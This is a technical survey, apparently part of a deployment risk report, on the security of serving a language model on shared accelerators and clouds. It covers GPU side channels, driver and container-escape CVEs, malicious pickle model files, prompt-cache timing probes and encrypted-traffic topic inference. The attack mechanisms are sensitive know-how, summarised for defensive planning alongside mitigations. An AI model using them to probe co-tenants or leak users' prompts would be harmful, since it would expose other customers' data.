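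In 2023, researchers studying the translation buffers of several NVIDIA GPUs found the first component that Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) leaves shared between instances. MIG was supposed to partition the whole memory system, but the last-level translation buffer still served every core on the chip, and the researchers used it to build a covert channel between two instances. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) adds two more shared components. One is the memory clock, whose frequency the GPU adjusts to the workload, so giving each instance separate memory isn't enough to isolate it. The other is the hardware for encoding and decoding video and images.

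*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) attacks MIG's L2 cache partitions using memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) summarizes the finding as some remaining leakage across the partitions when programs use such barriers. *Behind Bars* also notes that NVIDIA's documentation describes MIG as a foundation of the company's protected environments for confidential computing, so the flaw could matter beyond ordinary clouds.

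*Migraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026) instead exploits page faults, which occur when a program uses a page that isn't in GPU memory and the system has to fetch it. Instances compete to have their faults handled, so one tenant can detect another's. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the leak remains even when the provider gives the instances to VMs as separate vGPUs. A separate driver in each VM therefore isn't a complete remedy. A model whose data all stay in GPU memory should cause few page faults, so it's probably a poor target for this attack.

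### Counting reads on the GH200

*PAGE404* concerns NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but this is slower than reading its own. The system therefore moves pages that the GPU reads often into GPU memory.

The GPU keeps a counter for each 2 MB range of CPU memory that it is reading. After 256 reads, it notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last. But the chip has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. When a set is full, the next range reuses one of its counters, which erases the old count.

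MIG doesn't divide the counters between tenants, so one tenant can erase another's counts. To detect this, the attacker reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few reads needed to reach 256. If the counter is intact, the page moves to GPU memory and reads become much faster. If reads stay slow, another program took over the counter during the pause.

Two cooperating programs in separate instances used this to send 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. With two sets of counters, they sent 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors. At the slower rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds, while sending the firm's 16 GB of weights would take about 174 days. Both require a malicious program already inside the firm's instance.

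The second leak is in the driver, which containers on one GH200 share. The driver handles page faults and other memory requests as well as moving pages, so when it is busy, the attacker's page moves later. The attacker can normally make 20 to 30 reads before the page moves, and a higher number means that someone else is using the driver. As a covert channel, this reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the attempts.

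### Which model, and how long an answer

Different programs also produce recognisable patterns of delay. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays while known programs ran in another instance, trained classifiers on the recordings, and tested the classifiers on further recordings.

| What the attacker tried to identify | Choices | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, same machine | 20 | 94% |
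| Language model, another provider's machine | 20 | 72% |
| GPU sample program | 25 | 94% |
| CPU benchmark, from its effect on the driver | 25 | 89% |
| GPU routine, from the counters instead of the delays | 10 | about 95% |

Random guessing would identify the language model correctly one time in 20, so even 72% is a strong result. All five classifiers scored above 90% on the same machine. But the attacker only had to choose from a list of small models, the largest with about 3 billion weights, and had recorded all of them beforehand. The classifier for the other provider's machine relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A commercial server may load its model once and then run for weeks, so an attacker who arrives later would miss that burst.

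The result for CPU programs is surprising because the victim doesn't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock that the driver must take before reading a process's memory map. But that lock belongs to a single process, so it isn't obvious why another tenant's memory operations would cause a delay. The measurements may well be right even if the explanation is incomplete.

For the last row, the researchers changed the victim programs to keep their data in ordinary CPU memory. The counters only record the GPU's reads from that memory, so they wouldn't record any activity from a model that fits entirely in GPU memory.

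The attack also estimated the total number of tokens in a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test ran 20 short prompts, one at a time, on a single small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. The number of tokens determines how long the process runs, and the attacker could tell when the process ended from the way it released memory.

The model took about 39 seconds to generate 128 tokens, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.5 seconds. On a server that generates 50 tokens per second, the same error in time would be about 75 tokens. A server also keeps its process running between requests, which removes the signal that marked the end, and batching would mix several answers together. The 4.6-token error is good evidence that the driver leaks timing, but it isn't good evidence that a neighbour could measure the prompts sent to a busy service.

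### Is this a security problem?

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the second reason doesn't apply to their attacks, which don't require the tenants to share a physical link. The attacks use the counters and the driver, which separate MIG instances share. The researchers add that in servers with several GH200 modules, tenants could also affect each other through the driver and memory management.

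NVIDIA's first reason describes the results fairly. The attacks recovered no text or weights. The reviewers who accepted the paper also wanted to see stronger attacks, and questioned whether the ones shown would work on other kinds of system. The leak hardly matters to a firm that serves a well-known open model and doesn't mind if other tenants can tell when it is busy.

The covert channel matters more where a tenant relies on MIG to contain software it doesn't trust, such as a third-party plug-in with access to keys, because 8,500 bits per second is ample for leaking them. Attackers may also be able to improve the side channel. Different tenants can have pages in the same 2 MB range, and the counters combine their reads. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could bring a counter close to 256, let the victim run, and then work out how often the victim used the range from the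 number of reads still needed to reach 256. They expect this estimate to be within 5% of the true number but haven't demonstrated it on a language model.

A proper fix would give each instance its own counters and its own share of the driver's time. Adding the counters requires new hardware. Separate vGPU drivers might help with the driver's time, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm systems like the GH200, and the instances might then compete for the manager program on the host instead. Until a fix is available, tenants can reduce the exposure by keeping all of a model's data in GPU memory.

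### Apple's Neural Engine

The Neural Engine is a separate circuit for neural networks in Apple's phones and Macs, and its tenants are the apps on one device. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reverse-engineers the circuit and tests on an M1 what one app can learn about another's use of it.

The engine runs one job at a time from a single queue. A small matrix multiplication took about 153 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and 355 when another process kept it busy. By repeatedly timing this multiplication, a program can tell when another is using the engine. It learns little about the size of the other program's jobs, since making them 64 times larger raised the delay only from 333 to 395 microseconds.

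Bryngelson estimates the channel's capacity at 20 to 50 bits per second, based on the shortest bursts of activity he could detect, which lasted 20 milliseconds. He sent his 16-bit test message at only 2.5 bits per second, and it arrived with two errors.

No data leaked in one test. In another, three processes ran different networks at the same time, and all 9,000 results they checked were correct. The engine also has a secure mode that gives one process exclusive use and cuts the power before and after, so that no data remains for the next process.

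This leak is much smaller than the one *SLAC* describes for the GPU on the same chip, which goes through the system-level cache. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bryngelson measured waiting times and didn't try a cache attack on the Neural Engine. An app that needs to conceal when it runs a model would have to send jobs at a constant rate, which uses power even when there is nothing to compute.

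### Other inference chips

For most other accelerators there are few published attacks, so a buyer has to ask which parts the tenants would have in common. Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2020), in *SESAME*, give a useful list for chips that do only inference:

| Common resource | What can go wrong | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Changes in traffic reveal the layers and their sizes | Make the traffic independent of the data |
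| Scratch memory | A tenant reads another's leftover data | Check the limits of each tenant's area and erase secrets after use |
| Instruction queues | Tenants signal to each other by filling them | Separate queues |
| Queues that coordinate loading and computing | A tenant makes another compute before its data are ready | Separate queues |
| Arithmetic units | A tenant observes another's operations | Separate units and buffers |
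| Arithmetic that skips zeros | Running time reveals weights or inputs | Turn the shortcut off for private data |

Most of these problems require two tenants to use the chip at the same time. If they take turns, the main dangers inside the chip are data left in the scratch memory and running times that depend on the data, which can happen when the chip uses shortcuts such as skipping zeros. LeftoverLocals later showed on real GPUs that data left in scratch memory can leak.

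Banerjee and colleagues built the remedies into an open accelerator design on an FPGA. A classifier that had used memory traffic to distinguish the layers of three well-known image networks could no longer do so. Inference took between 4% and 35% longer, depending on which protections were on. No commercial GPU offers this choice of protections, but the figures suggest that a chip designed for sharing wouldn't have to be very slow.

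### What a slice saves

A slice costs less than a whole card, but the saving depends on the size of the model. The 40 GB A100 can be split into instances of 5, 10 and 20 GB, among other sizes. The firm's model takes up 16 GB, so the firm needs a 20 GB instance, and only two of those fit on a card. Each has half of the card's 1,555 GB per second of memory bandwidth, which allows at most about 48 tokens per second. Renting the whole card should therefore cost at most about twice as much and would double the maximum decoding speed.

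With 4-bit weights, the model would fit in a 10 GB instance, so three tenants could share one card at a considerable saving. If the firm accepts the remaining leaks in return, it should insist on MIG, because "a share of a GPU" may mean time-slicing.

A customer who rents a whole card shares it with no one during the rental, but other customers use it before and after. The provider therefore has to erase the card's memory between customers, including the scratch memory in its cores.

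## Drivers, firmware and serving software

Caches and shared buffers leak data even when the hardware works as designed, but usually slowly and with errors. A software bug can be much worse, because an attacker may be able to use a faulty driver or server program to copy prompts and weights directly from memory. An accelerator adds a lot of software to a server, some of it in the operating system's kernel, but the internet-facing programs are much the same with or without an accelerator.

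### The layers of software

On a CPU-only server, a serving program receives the requests and a framework such as PyTorch describes the network. A maths library does the arithmetic, and the kernel manages memory and devices. (llama.cpp combines the first three in one program.) An NVIDIA GPU adds something at nearly every level:

| Layer | CPU only | Added for the GPU | What a bug can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
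| Serving program and framework | llama.cpp, vLLM or Triton; PyTorch | GPU versions of the same code | Everything in the process, including weights, prompts and passwords |
| Maths library | OpenBLAS, oneDNN | cuBLAS, cuDNN | The same |
| Runtime and compiler | Usually none | CUDA runtime; a compiler that produces code for the particular GPU | The same |
| Kernel | Linux | NVIDIA's kernel modules | The whole host and every container on it |
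| Firmware | BIOS, CPU microcode | The GPU's own firmware | The device and its memory, possibly more |
| Monitoring | Node Exporter | DCGM Exporter | Data about the hardware and its use |

The first three layers run in a single process with ordinary user privileges. An attacker who takes over that process gets the model and its users' prompts, but still has to compromise the kernel to reach other tenants. A bug in the kernel layer removes that last barrier. The GPU's firmware runs on a small processor on the card and does much of the work the driver used to do. NVIDIA doesn't publish the firmware's source code.

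In *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) found published flaws in the frameworks, packages and libraries of AI systems. They consider it infeasible to verify all this code because there is so much of it and it keeps changing.

A CPU-only server also runs a lot of privileged code. Ubuntu's *USN-8663-1*, a notice about a Linux update, lists fixes in the kernel's cryptography and disk code, among many other parts. It also covers a fault in some AMD Zen 2 processors that could let a local attacker corrupt instructions running with higher privileges. The same update fixes the driver for Intel's NPU and the kernel's general framework for accelerators. A server without an accelerator can leave out those two parts, but it still needs the disk code.

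### What the number of published flaws measures

Each published flaw normally gets a CVE number in a public catalogue. NVIDIA announced 114 such flaws on 30 September 2026. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, 98 were in the display driver, including its kernel layer and firmware. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. The other 16 flaws were in the vGPU software, which divides a card between virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the worst of these a score of 9.9 out of 10.

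Earlier announcements were much shorter. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101448* (October 2025) lists 6 flaws in the Linux driver, and its *SB2026051922* (May 2026) lists 15 in NVIDIA's GPU drivers. These totals cover different sets of products, so the differences between them don't measure changes in the driver's security.

stack.watch, an unofficial database, counts 75 flaws in NVIDIA products in 2021, 28 in 2023, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026. The fifteenfold rise after 2023 probably came from more people looking for flaws in more NVIDIA products, rather than from the software becoming 15 times worse. The earlier drop probably doesn't mean that the software had become much safer either. NVIDIA also began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022, which makes flaws easier to find.

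A GPU server needs both the driver and the Linux kernel, but comparing the two by CVE count would be even more misleading. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have given a CVE number to almost every fix that might affect security, which produces thousands a year. The kernel would look far worse than NVIDIA's driver, largely because of that policy.

Severity ratings also vary. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 of the May flaws as low, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that most have a high-severity label. The ratings may differ because an attacker already needs an account on the machine, so the flaws pose little risk on a private workstation but a serious one on a shared server. The flaw counts are poor evidence that one platform is safer than another, though they are good evidence that an operator will have to install driver updates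 several times a year.

### Why the driver matters most

To use a GPU, a program opens a file that represents the device and sends requests through it to the driver's kernel modules. NVIDIA's libraries normally prepare these requests, but the security company Quarkslab notes that anyone can write them directly with the help of the published source files, and that most request types are open to unprivileged users.

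The driver runs with kernel privileges and has to handle any combination of sizes, addresses and object numbers that an attacker might send. An operator can't block all requests to the driver because the model needs to make them too.

Quarkslab found two flaws in a GPU driver. One request type lets a program map memory that the driver has already allocated. If that memory belonged to no GPU, the driver still tried to look up its GPU, followed a null pointer and crashed. After the crash, the kernel freed memory that one of the driver's internal records still pointed to, which was the second flaw. An ordinary program could combine the two flaws to read and write the kernel's memory. Quarkslab demonstrated this on a laptop, not on a shared server.

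NVIDIA released fixes in October 2025. The driver now skips operations that need a GPU when the memory has no GPU associated with it, and it stores the record more safely in the function where the crash occurred. Quarkslab warns that other functions still store the record the old way and might be vulnerable after a different crash, though it didn't test them.

A flaw from May 2026 appears to require less ingenuity to exploit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes a fault in the driver's kernel layer that lets a user gain improper access to GPU resources, which could lead to data theft and code execution. GCVE, another vulnerability database, classifies the cause as a missing authorization check. The attacker needs only a low-privilege local account, and no other user has to do anything, which gives the flaw a score of 7.8. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026) records no known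 exploitation at the time of the assessment.

Remote clients normally can't reach either kind of flaw without first taking over the serving program, which receives their text and chooses what requests to send to the driver.

Co-tenants are much better placed to attack in design B, where the firm rents a GPU slice in a container. Every tenant with a slice can send requests to the same kernel modules. If one tenant takes over the kernel, MIG's separate memory no longer protects the others. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU in this design, is also privileged. An attacker can also use driver faults to extend a hardware attack, as in GPUBreach, which starts with bit flips in GPU memory.

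In design A, the provider can withhold the GPU's device files from the firm's container and neighbouring containers, so they can't reach the driver even if the server has one. In design C, the driver runs in the firm's own VM, where a fault mainly helps someone who has already broken in. A VM with a vGPU is less isolated, because a manager program remains on the host. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the flaw that scored 9.9 is in that program.

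The provider has to update the host's driver in design B, whereas the firm updates its own in design C. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, told its members to prioritize updating multi-user GPU systems and those that run outsiders' programs. It also warned that the updates may require a reboot, which on a shared server interrupts every tenant. A provider may postpone an update for that reason, so the firm should check the driver version, which it can usually read from inside its container.

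### A monitoring tool on the open internet

Some accelerator software is dangerous mainly because of how people deploy it. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes the temperature, power use, memory use and workload of a server's GPUs on a web page for monitoring systems. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could open this page without a login. The servers contained over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

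On these servers, anyone could find out when a neighbour was busy by reading a web page, without the careful timing measurements that tenants who share a GPU need.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages. An outsider could crash the exporter by opening many long requests to these pages until it ran out of memory, and this might also slow the model on the same host. Lava at first blamed the operators, but then found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin in July 2026.

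A CPU-only server has no DCGM Exporter, but it may run Node Exporter, a general monitoring tool that can be just as exposed. Lava found 12,096 public hosts where Node Exporter revealed details of high-speed network cards and, in some cases, the kernel version. Restricting both tools to a private network blocks outside access without slowing the model.

### Inference servers

Triton is NVIDIA's program for serving models over a network, and it can run them on a CPU or a GPU. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described three flaws in Triton that together let an attacker take over the server without logging in.

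The attack started in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. This part exchanges data with the main program through a region of shared memory, and an error message revealed the region's name, which should have stayed private. Triton also lets clients name a shared memory region for their own inputs and outputs, but it didn't check whether that name belonged to an internal region. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name to read and change the server's internal data, and from there run code. The attack doesn't depend on whether the model runs on a CPU or an accelerator. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

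More Triton vulnerabilities followed in 2026. According to vuln.today, an unofficial database, CVE-2026-24207 lets remote attackers without an account bypass Triton's authentication. On 18 August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed versions before 26.05 as vulnerable. Three weeks later, the Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06, so a firm that had updated to 26.05 in August had to update again in September.

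Even with regular updates, an inference server is exposed between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. A firm can reduce the risk by putting a small gateway in front of the server. The gateway checks each customer's login and forwards only the request types the service needs. It can therefore block requests to load models or name memory regions, which customers who send prompts have no reason to make. The gateway is another program to maintain, but the delay it adds should be tiny compared with the time the model takes to answer.

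### Model files that run code

An attacker may not need a flaw in the server if the operator loads a malicious model. Many PyTorch models come in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Those instructions can call functions, including one that starts another program, so loading the file can run its author's code before the model computes anything. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

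PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that is meant to accept only weights and a few harmless types of object. It became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability that let a crafted file run code even in the restricted mode of earlier versions. Operators who had followed the standard advice to use that mode were therefore exposed until they updated.

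Weights are safer in a format that has no instructions to run, such as safetensors or llama.cpp's GGUF. These formats store numbers and descriptions of them, although a bug in the program that reads the file can still be dangerous. The operator also has to check what comes with the weights, because some model repositories include Python code that the loading program will run if the user permits it. Converting an old file to safetensors takes a few minutes, but it should be done on an isolated machine because the conversion has to load the old file first.

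The firm trained its own weights, so its main risk comes from files made by others, such as a downloaded base model or a small task-specific add-on. Malicious code in one of these files would run inside the serving process, with access to the weights and the customers' prompts. On a GPU server, the code could also send requests to the driver and, if the driver had a flaw, exploit it to take control of the whole host.

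### Shared prompt caches

Serving programs often keep the KV cache of a finished prompt in case another request begins with the same text. The program can then skip prefill for the matching part and start answering sooner. If customers share this cache, one can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and time the first token of the reply. An unusually fast first token suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

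In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services. They sent a prompt from one account, repeated it from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. They detected caching at eight services and caches shared between customers at seven, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers reported the findings to them.

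The researchers sent both sets of prompts themselves, so they showed that the caches were shared but did not steal a stranger's text. A real attacker has to guess the text from its first token onward, which is hopeless for an original letter but realistic for a standard form in which only a name or diagnosis varies.

This timing leak is easier to exploit on a slower platform. The 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 prompt tokens. Skipping that work saves 16 seconds on a CPU that performs one trillion operations per second, and about 0.05 seconds on a GPU that sustains 300 trillion. The first difference is obvious to a client, but the client may need to repeat the measurement to distinguish the second from network delays.

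Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents the attack. vLLM supports this by letting the operator attach a secret value to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same value can share cached data. Separate caches use more compute and memory. If every request starts with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, the server must process them once for each customer and store a separate copy of about 131 MB each time.

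### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can only watch a customer's internet connection, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi network, can see the size and timing of encrypted packets but not their contents. Most services send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so packet sizes reflect the lengths of the words.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to tell from packet sizes and timing alone whether a conversation was about the legality of money laundering. Across 28 language models, the classifiers often scored above 98%, where 100% is perfect.

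A classifier with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms if the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore considered a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many of the models, they could set the classifier so that every conversation it flagged was about money laundering, while it still found 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic. That might be enough for an observer who wants names for further investigation. But the observer has to choose the topic and collect training examples in advance, and the attack doesn't recover the text.

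After the disclosure, OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. This hides the true sizes and adds very little traffic, but it does not hide the timing. Sending several tokens together also blurs the timing, although the customer sees the answer appear in jumps. Both measures work the same way on a CPU and a GPU.

### How much follows the platform

Nearly all of the practical exposure to remote clients and network observers comes from the service rather than the processor it runs on. The driver flaws of May 2026 required local access, whereas the Triton flaws required only a network connection, which far more people have. Moving the model from a GPU to a CPU would not change the Triton flaws, the malicious model file or the packet sizes, and it would make the shared prompt cache easier to probe.

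The platform matters much more for attacks by co-tenants. In design B, a single flaw in the shared driver can expose all of a neighbour's data, while the timing attacks on MIG have so far revealed only which model was running and roughly how much text it processed. The firm should therefore give more weight to the risk of sharing a driver with strangers than to the risk of sharing counters or translation buffers.

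## Containers and virtual machines

Containers on the same host share its kernel, while virtual machines (VMs) share only the hypervisor and the hardware. A VM is therefore the stronger barrier, with or without a GPU, but a GPU adds risks to both. Connecting a container to a GPU requires privileged software on the host, and flaws in that software have repeatedly let attackers escape the container. A VM with its own GPU controls a device that can write directly to the host's memory.

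### What lies behind each wall

Programs ask the kernel for services through system calls, and all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker, a program for running containers, blocks only about 44 of them by default. A serious bug in the kernel code that handles any of the others could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

In a VM, system calls go to the VM's own kernel. The hypervisor exposes little more than a few special calls and simulated disks and network cards, but attackers sometimes find bugs there. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in VMware's virtualisation products that attackers were already exploiting.

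### How a GPU gets into a container

A new container has no access to the GPU. To use it, a program in the container needs the driver's device files and NVIDIA's driver libraries. The libraries have to match the version of the driver in the host's kernel, so a customer can't reliably pack them into the container image, the bundle of files from which the container starts. Software on the host has to add them each time a container starts.

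NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the company's Container Toolkit does this with Docker:

1. Docker prepares a description of the new container, including its files, its settings and the GPUs it should get.
2. NVIDIA's runtime, a thin wrapper around the standard program runC, adds a hook to this description. A hook is a program that runs on the host at a set point in the container's life.
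3. runC creates the container but doesn't yet start the customer's program.
4. The hook reads the description and calls another NVIDIA tool, which places the chosen device files and the host's driver libraries inside the container.
5. The customer's program starts and sends its requests through the device files to the host's driver.

The toolkit now does less of this work itself. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since version 1.18.0 it generates by default a list of the required devices and files in a standard format called the Container Device Interface (CDI). The container software can then add them directly. Hooks still do some of the remaining jobs, such as updating the container's index of libraries.

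The hook needs high privileges because it changes the container from outside. It also has to handle files and settings from the container image, which a hostile customer may have supplied. The toolkit's worst flaws result from this combination.

### Five flaws in the Container Toolkit

In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use error that Wiz had reported at the start of that month. In such an error, a privileged program checks that a file path is harmless and then uses it a moment later. If an attacker changes what the path refers to in between, the program uses something it never checked. Here, a malicious container image could gain access to the host's file system, and the attacker could then take over the host.

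Trend Micro, another security company, found that the September update was incomplete and that systems with it installed might still let a container escape. NVIDIA released another fix in February 2025 for the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359.

Wiz found a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, better known as NVIDIAScape, and submitted it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, one of the toolkit's hooks inherited environment variables from the container image. Programs read these named settings when they start, and some affect how Linux loads a program's code. An attacker could use one to make the hook load a library from the image, which then ran with full control of the host. The attack needs no precise timing or memory corruption, so it's far more reliable than the cache attacks on the same server.

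| Flaw | Published | Severity out of 10 | Toolkit versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 |

NVIDIA also fixed CVE-2025-23267 in July 2025. According to a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-23267*, 2025), a malicious image could make another hook follow a misleading link to a file, which might let the attacker alter data or disrupt the service.

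The toolkit's flaw from July 2026 is another time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it came nearly two years after the first fix for this kind of bug. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists code execution and higher privileges among the flaw's possible effects, and Red Hat gives 1.19.1 as the version with the fix.

NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* notes that the 2024 flaw doesn't affect systems that use CDI. But an operator who switched to CDI to avoid that flaw could have been exposed to NVIDIAScape, which in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 affected only systems that used CDI.

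Administrators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the hook behind NVIDIAScape. The hook lets a container use a newer version of CUDA than the host's driver normally supports, so turning it off may break containers that depend on this. Updating the toolkit is the better fix. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs the toolkit on clusters. Wiz and ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi that publishes security notices, disagree on whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator is affected. Administrators can instead check the version of the toolkit itself. Versions 1.17.8 and later fix NVIDIAScape, but only 1.19.1 and later also fix the 2026 flaw.

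### Who could use these flaws

Wiz estimates that NVIDIAScape affected about 37% of cloud environments (Çıtak, 2025), but doesn't explain this figure in its technical account of the flaw. The company sells software that scans customers' cloud accounts for vulnerable programs, so the estimate probably comes from those customers, who may not be typical of cloud users.

The corresponding figure for the 2024 flaw is also ambiguous. Wiz's headline figure was "over 35% of cloud environments", while SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* reports more than 35% of those that use NVIDIA GPUs, which would be far fewer environments. Either way, the estimates describe how widely people had installed the vulnerable software, not how often a stranger could attack it.

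An attacker must run a malicious image on the host to exploit NVIDIAScape. A remote client who takes over the firm's serving program can't do this directly, because the hook runs before that program starts. A co-tenant in design B can do it easily if the provider lets customers bring their own images. Wiz considers such services most at risk, since one customer could take control of the host and read or alter every other customer's models and data. If the provider builds all the images and customers upload only weights, an attacker first needs another way to run an image.

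On a private server, an employee who runs a malicious image from a public collection gives the image's author the same opportunity.

A container that uses only the CPU doesn't need the toolkit, but it still needs runC, as a GPU container does. runC is also privileged and has had flaws too. In January 2024, its developers fixed CVE-2024-21626, which could let a container reach the host's files.

A toolkit flaw could still expose the firm's CPU-only container in design A if another tenant on the server uses a GPU. That tenant could escape through the toolkit and then read the memory of every container on the server. The firm should therefore ask for a server without the toolkit, not just a container without a GPU.

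### Giving a VM the whole card

In design C, the VM has sole use of a GPU through passthrough. The hypervisor disconnects the card from the host's driver and maps the card's control registers into the VM. The driver inside the VM can then operate the card almost as it would on a physical computer. No toolkit on the host has to process a customer's image. If the firm also uses containers inside its VM, a toolkit flaw gives an attacker control of only that VM.

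The driver gives the card the memory addresses to read and write, but it has only the VM's own numbering. Suppose the VM has 64 GB of memory, which the hypervisor has placed in one block starting at 200 GB in the host's memory. If the driver gives the card a write address of 1 GB, the IOMMU redirects the write to 201 GB. If the address is 70 GB, the IOMMU finds no entry for it and blocks the write.

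Two cards connected to the same PCIe switch may be able to bypass the IOMMU by exchanging data directly through the switch. Many switches have a feature that forces such transfers to go through the IOMMU. If Linux can't confirm that two devices are isolated from each other, it puts them in one group and won't split the group between VMs. Some hobbyists override this rule to use cheaper hardware, but a provider with untrusted tenants shouldn't.

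Passthrough has little effect on speed. Walters and colleagues found in 2014 that GPUs ran at 98% to 100% of their normal speed under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Those cards were much older, but the hypervisor still does very little once a card is working. The larger drawback is reduced flexibility. The card may access the VM's memory at any time, so the provider has to keep all of that memory in place and can't lend unused parts to other customers or easily move a running VM to another server.

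### Cleaning the card between customers

A customer's data can stay on a GPU after the rental ends. In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (2014), Maurice and colleagues report that, in several set-ups, a VM could recover data from an earlier VM that had used the same GPU. Some GPUs did erase their memory, but only as a side effect of preparing their error correction.

On a shared server, the host's driver can erase the card's memory before giving it to another program. With passthrough, the next customer controls the driver and could modify it to skip that step. The provider therefore has to erase the card's memory before the next VM starts and confirm that the erasure worked.

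An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can write at up to 3,350 GB per second, so overwriting all of it takes about 24 milliseconds, plus the time to restart the card. The firm renting the card can also overwrite its own data before it ends the rental, but not if the VM crashes first.

The card's firmware and settings can remain after the erasure. A customer with full control of the card might try to install altered firmware that survives a restart, in order to spy on the next customer. NVIDIA's recent GPUs check a digital signature before running firmware, which should prevent this unless the check has a flaw. The provider can also compare the installed firmware with a trusted copy after each rental.

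In 2019, the security company Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM, changed one bit in the firmware of the server's management chip and returned it. When the researchers rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling this firmware between customers. The test didn't involve a GPU, but the provider has to remove one customer's changes before the next customer arrives on every device that keeps firmware.

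### CPU attacks that cross VMs

A VM without a GPU avoids the problems of passthrough but still shares a CPU with other customers. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack on the hypervisor. It exploits the branch predictor, the part of a CPU that predicts which code a program will run next. The attacker's VM trains the predictor and then makes the CPU switch to QEMU, a program on the host that simulates the VM's devices. A wrong prediction makes QEMU briefly run unintended code, which leaves traces of secret data in the cache.

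On an AMD Zen 4 processor, VMScape read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, finding and copying a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes. At that speed, copying a thousand-word prompt would take three minutes, and copying the firm's 16 GB of weights would take about 16 years. The attack doesn't directly expose a neighbour's prompts, because each VM has its own QEMU process and the attacker reads the one serving their own VM. It mainly endangers secrets that the provider keeps in that process.

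SecurityWeek lists all AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones as affected. The Linux kernel documentation has a longer list that includes many Intel processors from Alder Lake (2021) onwards. Updated Linux systems clear the predictor before QEMU runs. In network tests by the Linux developer Gupta, this slowed one type of traffic by 4.3% and made almost no difference to several others. An inference server should slow down less, because it exchanges only a few bytes per token with its customers.

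*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes a more serious attack that reads the memory of another customer's VM. It builds on L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw from 2018 that lets a VM on some Intel processors read data in its core's level-1 cache, regardless of whose data it is. Cloud providers responded by clearing that cache before a VM runs and keeping different customers' VMs off the same core. These measures left a gap because the hypervisor could still run on one half of a core while the attacker's VM ran on the other.

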